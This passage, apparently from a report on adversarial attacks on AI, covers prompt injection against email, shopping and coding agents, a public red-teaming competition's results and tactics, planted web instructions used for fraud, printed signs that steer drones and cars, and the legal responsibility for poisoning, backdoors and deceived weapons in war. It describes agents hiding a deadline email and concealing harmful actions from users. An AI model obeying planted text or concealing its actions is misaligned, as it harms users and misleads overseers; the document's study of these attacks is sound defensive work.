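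Israeli intelligence officers described a cruder program to +972 Magazine in 2024. It took the number of people who normally lived in a house in Gaza and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who were thought to have left. If half the residents were thought to have left, the program counted five people in a house where ten normally lived. The officers said the army didn't check how many people were actually in each home. This is the same error as halving the count of detected civilians, because it applies an average to a single house where everyone may have stayed. The Israeli army said its procedures require an individual assessment of expected civilian harm for each target.

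An estimate of how many people are in a building, based on the building's type, is hard to inflate with imaginary people on a roof because it doesn't depend on what a camera sees. But it would badly undercount a house into which fighters had forced a hundred people. A program that counts people in live video could include hostages who arrive in view of the camera, but an adversary could add imaginary people to its count or keep real ones out of sight. A deployer could run both and treat a large difference as a reason to look again before firing.

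Neither kind of estimate shows why people are there. A deployer that gives every civilian full weight needs to know only how many there are. To discount shields, the software would have to distinguish a hostage or a volunteer from a neighbour, and a camera can't reliably do that. So the full-weight rule that Schmitt and Haque defend for coerced shields is also the easiest for a machine to follow. The software still has to recognise simulated people, which requires recording what each detection is based on and how far the sensors agree.

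People can add some of the information that a count leaves out, as the American colonel did in Mosul. The US military now has fewer staff to do this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has abolished its "civilian environment teams" and other mechanisms for limiting civilian harm, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026).

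## Prompt injection against civilian agents, vehicles and drones

Civilian AI systems are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows planted text that it should only read. An assistant that reads its owner's email can treat a sentence in an advertisement as an order, and a drone can land on a dangerous roof because somebody put up a sign there. The adversary doesn't have to compute a pattern or study a sensor, because ordinary sentences can be enough.

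### Why a model can obey what it reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent's prompt combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned into a single sequence of tokens. From that sequence, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply *y* is therefore

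$$P(y\mid s,u,d)$$

where *s* stands for the developer's instructions, *u* for the user's request and *d* for outside material such as an email or a web page. A planted instruction is part of *d*. Nothing in the calculation lets *d* influence the wording of a summary while preventing it from influencing the choice of a tool.

Developers use special tokens to label the parts of a model's input, such as where the user's turn begins or where a tool's output starts, and they train the model to give some parts more authority than others. But the model only learns a tendency to respect those labels, and well-chosen text can override it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) trace this weakness to the lack of any reliable mechanism for keeping instructions and data apart in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*.

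Older software can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model receives both together. For example, a program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database won't run a command contained in the name.

An agent can't ignore every instruction in outside material, because its job often includes following some of them. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on its website. If an attacker adds a step, the genuine and planted instructions look alike, and the model has to infer which ones the user would want it to follow. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers can't solve this problem once and move on.

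### The deadline that disappears

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which a user asks an AI agent to check for urgent emails. The agent calls its email tool, and the software puts the messages into the model's prompt. One email is about a critical contract deadline. Another looks like ordinary marketing, but its sender is fake and an attacker controls part of the text. The attacker uses that part to instruct the agent to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. The model requests the change, the software carries it out, and the model then writes a neat summary of the other messages.

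The agent has broken the user's instruction to report urgent emails and changed the mailbox without being asked. The user is the main victim, since missing the deadline could be expensive, but the other party to the contract may lose out too. The attacker never logged in to the account or took control of the agent, so this is an induced violation.

Ordinary access controls wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the assistant had permission to mark emails as read and may need that permission for legitimate work.

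The user would also have trouble noticing the attack. Anyone could see that the 3D-printed turtle wasn't a rifle, but this user sees only the summary, which looks normal. The deadline email is now marked as read, so it no longer stands out in the inbox. A log of the agent's actions would show the change, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complex for people to check effectively.

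### What a public competition measured

The email case is one of 41 scenarios from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to follow planted instructions. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The organisers left four pilot scenarios out of the published success rates, which ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

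Agents that used tools such as email or shopping accounts failed most often, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a computer through its screen and 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training.

In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and text planted in another customer's review tells the assistant to post one star instead and report that all went well. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final response, mainly on whether it concealed the attack. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the program's check.

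Because of this requirement, the published rates understate how often the agents did harm. About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the harmful action, and roughly half of those also passed the check on the response. For Claude Opus 4.5, 24% passed, which implies that about 2% of attempts led to the harmful action, four times its published rate. Concealment matters when the user could otherwise undo the harm, such as by deleting a wrong review, but some harm can't be undone even if the agent reports it, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

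### Attacks that work on many models

The organisers also ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model in the competition. Only 44 of these had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, but they worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they beat several weaker models. An attack that succeeds against a well-defended model therefore threatens many others, including models its author never tried.

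Some attacks also needed only small changes to work in other scenarios and against other models. One participant's template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with its own set of controls, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Other common tactics exploited the single sequence of tokens directly. Participants imitated the markers that separate one part of a prompt from another, or invented earlier messages in which the user had already agreed to the harmful action. Successful attacks of these kinds worked about 30% of the time when the organisers repeated them.

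### How to read the success rates

Participants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could see the whole conversation before the attack, and they knew which tool request would count as a success. To hide the deadline email, a real attacker would first have to learn that it existed and how the system identified it. The organisers also asked companies to switch off extra filters that normally screen the models' inputs and outputs. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted message.

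The rates may still understate how often a determined attacker would succeed, because they include every attempt, even beginners' first drafts. A real attacker could test drafts in private and send only the one that worked. When the organisers took attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model and repeated them on the same model, at least half succeeded.

Persistence also helps attackers. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. By the end, participants had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

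Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and advised on its design. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and found that most models attracted similar numbers of people, so favouritism by participants probably does not explain the ranking.

Newer models have replaced the ones in the competition, so the rates describe an earlier generation. In the organisers' data, the collected attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time, but only 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly biased against the older model because 344 of the attacks came from people who had already succeeded against it. Without those attacks, its failure rate would still be above 35%.

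### Instructions planted on the open web

Outside the laboratory, website owners have begun putting instructions for AI systems in text that human visitors rarely see. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. About 87% of the instructions were invisible to people viewing the pages normally. The real number is probably higher, because the researchers searched for known English phrasings.

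Few of the instructions were meant to steal anything. The largest group, 8,894, were meant to disrupt an AI system's work, usually by making it produce nonsense. 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI to include a particular phrase in its answer. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Some instructions counted in more than one group.

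Many of these prompt injections don't induce a violation. When a site owner makes an uninvited data-collecting program return random numbers, the program may be the one breaking a rule, since AI agents don't always respect a site's stated limits on automated access. A shop that secretly tells an assistant to praise its products more clearly induces a violation, because the user asked for an honest comparison and gets a biased one.

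To test whether the planted instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing them. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. In six of those runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it. Small models that received the page as plain text followed the instructions most often, at 8%. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows a sentence was invisible, so the planted instruction looks like any other line.

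Attack success rates on the full code of a page were low partly because the code was often too long for the model and the run failed. The tests also covered only summaries, so they don't measure how often an agent with a payment tool would obey an injected instruction. Such an agent can do more damage than a summariser when it obeys.

Google searched archived web pages and also found mostly pranks, marketing and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these attempts were crude and didn't use the advanced methods researchers had already published. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so it is hard to tell how much the threat grew.

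### Attempts and losses

Some of the pages are designed to make money. In March 2026, the security research group Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 described twelve live examples. One page had instructions for visiting agents to send $5,000 through a payment link, and others tried to make them donate or buy running shoes. Another advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Unit 42 calls this attempt the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but says it knows of no confirmed success against ad-checking agents in actual use.

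In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns that combined planted instructions with tricks to push the pages up search results. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one site that posed as the documentation for a piece of software. It told coding agents they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and explained how to pay in cryptocurrency. Zscaler sent its own agent to the site in a closed test environment, running it with each of 26 models, and the agent made the payment with four of them.

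The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models rated it as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real DeBank, but none did once Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. So an agent's vulnerability may depend on what else is in its prompt as well as on the model.

Zscaler also examined the cryptocurrency wallet behind the fake licence keys. SC Media reports that the wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. This is evidence against agents having paid the fee. Even a matching payment wouldn't have shown that an AI system made it, because the site also tried to deceive human programmers.

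Yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The live websites show that criminals attempted the fraud, and the sandbox tests show that some models would have paid, but neither shows that anyone lost money.

However, the scarcity of proven losses is weak evidence that few have occurred, because losses of this kind would be hard to find. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. A $3 payment by an authorised agent looks to a bank like any other small purchase. If the agent also leaves the payment out of its report to the user, as in the competition's hidden attacks, the victim may never complain.

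### Signs that steer cars and drones

Some engineers now use vision-language models to help robots make decisions. These models accept pictures as well as text and answer in words, which other software turns into movement. Any writing the camera records becomes part of the model's input, so an attacker can plant instructions on a printed sign, just as they can in an email.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on three tasks. A drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, a car had to decide what to do in traffic, and another drone had to find a particular police car. They used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B. Newer models have since replaced both.

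A randomly chosen sign often fails, so the researchers searched for effective ones. They used a language model to generate short phrases, tested which ones changed the target model's answer, and fed the results back to generate better phrases. A second program tried combinations of phrase, lettering colour and, in most tests, background colour. It kept the combinations that worked on the most pictures and generated more like them. The search needed only the target model's answers, not its internal calculations.

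They then tried the best signs on pictures that the search hadn't used. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer with no sign present, so the sign caused only some of its failures. In the driving tests, the sign raised InternVL's failure rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read could make this attack easier.

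The best rates on the pictures that the search used were 72.8% for landing and 81.8% for driving, both with GPT-4o. For finding the police car, the paper's introduction gives a top rate of 95.5%, but its results show 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL.

The researchers also put printed signs in front of a small robotic car with another robot blocking its way. Using photographs taken in varying light and positions, GPT-4o commanded the car to proceed 4% of the time without a sign, 88% with the sign on the other robot, and 93% with the sign to one side. InternVL's rates were 17%, 54% and 42%.

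In one case, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the car might collide with something, and then took the sign to mean that driving on was safe. A model's explanation isn't always a true account of how it reached its answer, but this one does show that the model had recognised the danger, so better obstacle detection alone wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

### Commands and false labels

The wording of a sign mattered more than its colours in most of the tests. In the landing tests with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen colours but poor wording succeeded 6% of the time, signs with good wording but plain colours 26%, and signs with both good wording and well-chosen colours 73%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English could also change the model's answer, so many passers-by might not understand what a sign was for.

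By contrast, a computed pattern of the kind that hides vehicles from detectors did poorly. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. This isn't a direct comparison with the signs, because the researchers tested the pattern on a different model, LLaVA. But a sign is much easier to make and carry than a pattern that fills most of a camera's view.

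Only some of these signs contain commands. The sign in front of the robotic car was an instruction to move. In the police car test, the attacker put the police department's name on a civilian vehicle, which is a false statement rather than a command. This is more like a false protected sign than the planted email, and a person who trusted the lettering might make the same mistake. A model trained never to follow commands on signs could still accept the lettering as evidence that the vehicle belongs to the police.

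Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the robot's task and the instructions its developer gave it. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a less informed attacker, who doesn't know what the user has asked and can't test signs on the deployed system. This attacker instead chooses signs in advance that models in general read and follow easily. Across ten models, the attacks succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in simulation. On a real ground vehicle, they succeeded more than 80% of the time, despite changes in distance and lighting. In a small experiment, models were more likely to follow a sign that addressed them by the name in their instructions.

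A different team did this work using its own method, so it isn't a replication of CHAI. It supports the broader finding that printed words can redirect these models, but it doesn't confirm CHAI's success rates.

Neither experiment shows that a sign could steer a commercial driverless taxi. Ling and colleagues note that vision-language models are still too slow for much of the safety-critical control of cars, where they mostly have a supporting role. The results matter more for slower robots and for drones that can hover while waiting for a model's output. They would also apply to cars if manufacturers gave these models more control over driving.

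A vehicle that ignored all writing and gestures from strangers would also be dangerous, because it has to stop when a road worker holds up a sign. Burbano and colleagues mention that driverless cars already have trouble understanding people who direct traffic at roadworks. Stopping is usually the safest response when a car is unsure what someone wants, but people can take advantage of that too.

### Stopping a driverless car with a cone

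In July 2023, activists from a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel found that placing a traffic cone on a driverless taxi's bonnet immobilised the car until someone removed the cone. The group was protesting against plans to let Waymo and Cruise expand their services in the city. State regulators approved the expansion the following month.

This is exploited compliance, because the activists relied on the rule that a car shouldn't drive when something may be wrong. An unexplained object on the bonnet is a sensible reason to stop. A human driver would get out and remove the cone, but an empty taxi has nobody to do this.

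A person standing in front of a driverless car stops it even better than a cone does, and the car doesn't have to misunderstand anything. In 2024 a woman in San Francisco filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo taxi and asked for her phone number while the car waited. The car was right not to drive into them, but the rule that protected the men also gave them power over the passenger, much as a weapon that spares civilians gives power to an enemy who takes hostages. Unlike the hostage-taker, the men put only themselves in front of the car, so their only victim was the passenger.

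Blocking a human driver is riskier, because a pedestrian who steps into the road can't be sure that the driver is paying attention or will choose to brake. The urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that this uncertainty makes many pedestrians wait. If everyone knows that driverless cars always stop, people can step out whenever they like, and the cars may become very slow in busy streets. This resembles the compliance paradox that false medical convoys create for armies.

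A manufacturer could discourage blocking by programming its cars to creep towards anyone in the way. That might move a prankster, but it would also endanger a child who had frozen in the road or someone who couldn't move quickly. As with human shields, a camera can't reliably show why a person is there. It is safer to keep the car still and give the passenger other help, such as a remote employee who can reroute the car or call the police.

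Most of these stops delay the car by only a few minutes, so it can be more cautious than a weapon facing a launcher that is about to fire. Stopping does more harm when the car blocks someone else. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department complained that driverless cars had repeatedly obstructed its crews. Those cars had mostly stopped without anyone tricking them, but a person who wanted to delay a fire engine could try using a cone to stop a car in its path.

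Planted text can also stop software agents. Malware authors tried to stop AI scanners this way, by planting forbidden requests for them to read. About 8% of the planted instructions in Unit 42's data tried to restrict an AI assistant's access to a page. This may be harmless if the page's owner only wants to keep data collectors out, but a scammer could use it to make a user's assistant refuse to examine a fraudulent page.

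## Who is responsible in war

In the story of the turtle figurines, the occupying army's guns kill the villagers, but its enemy designed the turtles and had a vendor hand them out. Each side can accuse the other of being the attacker, because the army didn't know that its guns would fire at a turtle and the enemy didn't fire them. Kwik worries more about how this affects the planning of attacks than about any later trial. If each side believes that an attacker's duties belong to the other, both may neglect them, and civilians will suffer.

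### Why it matters who the attacker is

Attackers have the heaviest duties under the law of war because only they must follow the proportionality rule and take precautions in attack. A side conducting some other military operation must distinguish civilians from fighters, take constant care to spare civilians, and protect those under its own control as far as it can. Kwik thinks these lighter duties forbid a trick that will obviously make a weapon attack indiscriminately in a crowded street. But they don't include the proportionality rule, so a side using a trick whose danger is less obvious wouldn't have to weigh the likely civilian deaths against the military gain.

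Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, and handing someone a plastic turtle is not a violent act. Lawyers had already faced this problem with malware, which is only data but can cut off a hospital's electricity, and they began to look at an operation's effects as well as its method. Several states, including Denmark, Norway and the United States, also count foreseeable indirect effects, according to *Contesting and redirecting ongoing attacks*, an analysis from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. One such effect would be the death of an intensive-care patient after the power fails. The turtle harms a villager in a similarly indirect way, because its pattern causes the wrong label and the wrong label leads to the shot.

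The usual test for an attack is whether someone could reasonably expect the operation to kill or injure people or damage property. Looking only at effects would make people attackers because of harm that nobody could have predicted. CCDCOE adds that an attacker need not wish to cause harm. A person who acts deliberately, knowing that violence will follow, is attacking even if the real aim is to save a barracks.

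Calling something an attack doesn't make it illegal. It means that whoever did it had to think first about who else might get hurt.

### Taking control of a weapon

The Oslo Manual is a restatement of the law of war by a group of experts, not a treaty. Under its chapter on weapons, Dinstein and Dahl's *Remote and Autonomous Weapons* (2020), anyone who seizes control of a weapon is responsible for its later use, to the extent of that control and for as long as it lasts. The experts' comments also cover hackers who gain only partial control.

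| What the hacker does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Takes complete control of the weapon | The hacker, who must follow all the rules for attackers |
| Knowingly makes it fire at a target, or a kind of target, that the hacker has chosen | The hacker |
| Interferes in order to make it hit civilians or attack indiscriminately | The hacker |
| Foreseeably makes the enemy's attacks indiscriminate | The hacker has probably broken the duties to take constant care and to protect civilians |
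| Struggles with the owner for control until the weapon crashes and harms civilians | It may be impossible to hold either side responsible |

An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't or can't aim it at a specific military target. The experts don't mention responsibility for the attack itself when hackers only foresee that an attack will be indiscriminate, and Kwik infers that the attacker's duties stay with the deployer. The experts' wording is awkward because it refers back to hackers who intend the harm, but Kwik's reading makes more sense because the experts had already dealt with intended harm.

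A pattern on a bag interferes with a weapon without hacking it, so the Oslo Manual can be applied to such a pattern only by analogy. The experts also seem to give up too quickly on the question of contested control. CCDCOE argues that a defender bears at least some responsibility if it could predict that its intervention would put its own civilians at greater risk.

### Deflecting a shot

Boothby (2018), in *Highly Automated and Autonomous Technologies*, uses the term "parry" for when a side under fire deflects an enemy missile without caring where else it goes. In his view, the side that fired the missile remains the attacker, because the defender isn't trying to use the missile as its own weapon. The deflection stops being a parry once the defender effectively decides what, or what kind of thing, the missile will hit.

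Ukraine has sent Russian drones off course with false navigation signals, some of them into Belarus. One analyst told Euronews (2024) that the operators turn a drone away gradually instead of giving it a target in the opposite direction, which could explain why the drones enter Belarus instead of Russia. These signals deceive a navigation receiver, not an AI model, but they raise the same question of responsibility. Operators who only want the drones to miss Ukrainian cities are deflecting an attack, but they would be choosing a target if they steered a drone towards a particular Belarusian town.

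A defender might also send a missile back where it came from. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (Van Benthem, 2021) argues that this is an attack. CCDCOE agrees, and gives the example of a state that hijacks a missile and sends it into a civilian neighbourhood on the enemy's side. That state can't justify this by its duty to protect its own people, because the duty covers only feasible measures, and CCDCOE doesn't count an illegal measure as feasible.

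Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, returned to the subject in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026). He still thinks it is hard to call mere deflection an attack, but he sees a strong argument that a defender who takes over a missile and uses it to harm the enemy has become the attacker. He leaves open the many cases in between, which include most adversarial patterns.

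### What the adversary could foresee

Kwik proposes a test for those cases based on what the adversary wanted, knew or could foresee. He applies it to the five strategies he identified, using terms from criminal law. "Purpose" means that the adversary wants the harm, "knowledge" means that the adversary is virtually certain the harm will follow, and "recklessness" means that the adversary thinks the harm is very likely.

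| Adversary's strategy | Attitude to harming the deployer's forces | Attitude to harming civilians | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military false positive: the weapon fires on its own side | Purpose | Knowledge, recklessness or neither | Yes |
| Civilian false positive: the weapon fires on civilians | Knowledge, recklessness or neither | Purpose | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive: the weapon wastes its fire on anything | Knowledge, recklessness or neither | Knowledge, recklessness or neither | Yes, if the adversary could reasonably foresee the harm |
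| False negative: the weapon overlooks a real target | None | None | No, though possibly yes if it seriously weakens the deployer's operations |
| Random drop: the weapon becomes less accurate | Recklessness or none | Recklessness or none | Yes, if the adversary could reasonably foresee the harm |

An adversary can be an attacker if the harm was foreseeable, even if it didn't want anyone to get hurt. Kwik deliberately goes further than the Oslo Manual on this point because people often can't see what an adversarial pattern does. Even a careful deployer may not learn that its guns fire at turtles until they start firing. If the attacker's duties stayed with the deployer, it couldn't carry them out, and the adversary, who knew exactly what effect the turtles would have, would be free to ignore them. This is a good reason to put the duties on the adversary.

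The test is harder to apply when neither side can foresee much. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Kwik imagines an intruder drone that joins an enemy swarm and sends false messages to the other drones. The swarm's behaviour emerges from many small interactions, so perhaps nobody could predict what it would attack. He concedes that this stretches his framework. But the adversary knows it is disrupting armed drones, and if there are civilians below, it can foresee that someone may die, even if it can't foresee who.

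### Applying the three approaches

Suppose an adversary hands out patterned bags at a market within range of sentry guns that will mistake the bags for rifles. If the adversary wants the shoppers dead, it is the attacker under all three approaches. It has chosen whom the guns will shoot rather than parrying an attack, and it intends to kill civilians.

The approaches give different answers if the adversary only wants the guns to waste ammunition while its soldiers slip past the town. Kwik would still call the adversary the attacker, since anyone can foresee that shoppers will carry bags from a market. Under the Oslo Manual, the answer depends on whether the adversary has chosen people with bags as a category of target. If it has only made the guns indiscriminate, the deployer keeps the attacker's duties. Boothby's idea of a parry fits poorly, because the shoppers weren't already in the path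 of a shot. The guns would not have fired at them until they picked up the bags.

A uniform that hides soldiers from the weapon causes no violence, so its wearers aren't attacking under any of the three approaches. This is open to some argument, because states disagree about whether disabling something counts as damaging it. CCDCOE lists France, Germany and Japan among those that would call a cyber operation an attack if it stopped its target from working, while Denmark, Israel and Peru require physical damage. But even if hiding were an attack, the wearers would have few precautions to take, because the uniform by itself doesn't endanger civilians. That would change if the weapon, unable to find the soldiers, predictably shot at farmers in the next field.

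An adversary might paint a pattern on a roof that makes a drone crash into a block of flats. If the adversary wants to kill the residents, this is an attack on civilians. If it only wants to destroy the drone, painting the pattern is still an attack under Kwik's test, but on a lawful target. The adversary must then consider how many residents may die and whether it could paint the pattern where the drone would fall into a field. A crew shooting down an aircraft over a city has the same duties. The other two approaches are less helpful here, because the adversary is neither aiming the drone's weapons nor deflecting a shot.

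Finally, suppose an adversary poisons training data to make a weapon more likely to fire, a month before the deployer plans to use it. Kwik thinks the harm is usually too uncertain for this to be an attack, though it may breach the duty of constant care. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there is a 50% chance that the deployer uses the weapon, a 20% chance that it then does so near civilians, and a 30% chance that the poisoning then makes the weapon shoot a civilian, the overall chance of a wrongful shooting is 3%. In the case of the bags at the market, the chance might be 90%. No rule sets how likely harm must be before it counts as foreseeable.

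Delay alone is a poor reason to excuse the poisoner. A landmine may also lie in the ground for a month before it hurts anyone, and the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol records a general feeling among the negotiators that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers someone. The better reason is that the deployer still has to decide whether, where and how to use the weapon, and has time to test it. If the poisoner wants civilians to die, that purpose is enough to make the poisoning an attack under Kwik's test, and the poisoner would be responsible too under the Oslo Manual.

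A backdoor removes much of the uncertainty, because the adversary chooses when and where to show the trigger. Kwik therefore considers backdoors the most likely of these techniques to count as attacks.

### Whose civilians get hurt

The Protocol defines an attack as violence "against the adversary". CCDCOE concludes that a state isn't attacking if it redirects an enemy missile into a neighbourhood under its own control. The turtle example meets the Protocol's condition because the villagers live under the deployer's occupation. The Protocol expressly applies its rules on attacks to a state's own territory while the enemy controls it.

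But if the enemy still held the town and handed out the same turtles to its own people while the deployer's armed drones flew overhead, this wouldn't be an attack in CCDCOE's view. Nor would the false reports that Britain used to shift German V-1 strikes from central London towards the southern suburbs.

Kwik doesn't discuss this limit, and it leaves a gap in his test. A turtle could cause the same number of deaths on either side of the front line, but the proportionality rule would apply to the adversary on only one side. Other rules fill part of the gap. A state must do what it can to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, and it must respect their right to life under human rights law. CCDCOE finds a clear violation of that right where a state deliberately sends a missile into its own neighbourhood. A state that gave its own people turtles so that enemy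 drones would kill them would surely violate it too.

### What the deployer still has to do

One side's responsibility need not reduce the other's. If a state fires a missile at a military target and its enemy hijacks the missile to bomb a neighbourhood, CCDCOE considers these two separate attacks. By the same reasoning, shooting the villagers could be an attack by the deployer, and handing out the turtles could be a separate attack by the adversary.

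Kwik sometimes writes as though the attacker's duties move from one side to the other, but he insists that the deployer keeps important duties either way. It must make its systems resistant to tampering, monitor them, and intervene if they unexpectedly endanger civilians. As with human shields, the deployer still has its own obligations when the enemy commits a crime.

Suppose the guns kill 30 villagers, and a supervisor could have switched them off after the first two deaths but didn't. The adversary is responsible for all 30 deaths. The deployer is also responsible for 28 of them, and perhaps for the first two if it was careless in choosing or placing the guns. The total comes to at least 58 because each side broke its own duties to the same people, so one side's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's.

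After the shooting, the deployer must find out what went wrong before it uses the guns again, because it now knows that they can mistake a villager for a soldier. If it can't find the cause, it may have to withdraw them, even though that may be what the adversary wanted. The deployer could move the guns to places where civilians don't go, or require a person to approve each shot.

Appointing a supervisor isn't enough if that person can't keep up. Dinstein and Dahl warn that a person overseeing many weapons or attacks at once may be unable to monitor them properly. If automated guns killed thirty people within seconds, the deployer's mistake may have been to install guns that nobody could stop in time.

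### When states are responsible

A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of its armed forces in war is attributable to it, so both states in the turtle case may have to pay compensation. The enemy state is responsible if its soldiers made the turtles and used the vendor to distribute them, even if the vendor knew nothing about the pattern.

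State responsibility usually doesn't require proof that anybody intended a crime. An army that failed to take feasible precautions may have broken the law even if everyone involved believed the guns were safe. CCDCOE gives the example of a state that had the means to identify its target correctly but aimed a missile at a civilian neighbourhood because of poor intelligence. An honest belief that the target was military doesn't excuse the poor checking. A simple error of judgement, however, wouldn't breach the law.

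Interference can also harm countries that aren't fighting. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* describes three drones that crossed from Russia into Latvia on 7 May. One exploded at an oil storage site and damaged some empty tanks. Latvia summoned the Russian chargé d'affaires and protested. In Articles of War, Boothby asks whether the state that launches a weapon, the state that deflects it, or both would breach the UN Charter's ban on force in such a case. He doesn't settle the question but suggests it may matter what each state knew about where the weapon would go.

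### When individuals commit crimes

Criminal law deals with people, and a conviction usually depends on what the accused knew and intended. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person can commit a crime alone, jointly with others or "through another person", even if that other person isn't criminally responsible.

Suppose an adversary uses a pattern that makes an operator's screen show shoppers as riflemen, and the operator approves a strike that kills them. The operator made an honest mistake, but the adversary may have committed a war crime through that operator. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Kwik describes a similar problem in which an adversary manipulates a language model that advises a commander. He asks whether it was reasonable for the commander to follow the advice and whether the adversary could foresee that this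 would happen.

A sentry gun that fires by itself has no legal duties of its own, so it is better seen as a tool than as "another person". The adversary doesn't hold or control this tool in the ordinary sense, but criminal law has never required a killer to control every step. In an English case from 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse poison disguised as medicine for the baby. The nurse put it aside, but the nurse's own young child found it and gave it to the baby, who died. The court convicted the mother of murder, although neither the nurse nor the child knew about the poison.

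Treating the gun as a tool solves only part of the problem. The war crime that best fits distributing the turtles is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, so a prosecutor would first have to show that distributing them was an attack. If judges accepted only physical violence or full control of the weapon, the charge would fail even if the adversary clearly wanted the villagers dead. Kwik's test would help the prosecutor show that there was an attack, but the prosecutor would still have to prove the intent that the crime requires.

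The Rome Statute normally requires that a person means to cause a consequence or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have held that awareness of a risk isn't enough. An adversary who hands out bags to waste the enemy's ammunition, thinking that some shoppers may die, could therefore be an attacker on Kwik's test without committing a crime that the ICC can punish. Other courts may be stricter. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that this includes recklessness.

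A soldier who switched on a gun believing that it would fire only at fighters didn't intend to attack civilians. But once the soldier knows about the turtles, leaving the gun on while villagers carry them past might meet even the ICC's standard, because the soldier is aware of what will happen.

Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their forces. This rule is hard to apply when only the machine went wrong, because it requires someone under the commander to have committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one. Dinstein and Dahl list many others who might share responsibility, including the people who planned the mission, wrote the software, loaded the data or gave legal advice. They would treat negligence mainly as a matter for military discipline, while recklessness or gross negligence might be criminal, depending on the consequences. They admit that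 it isn't clear who is criminally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

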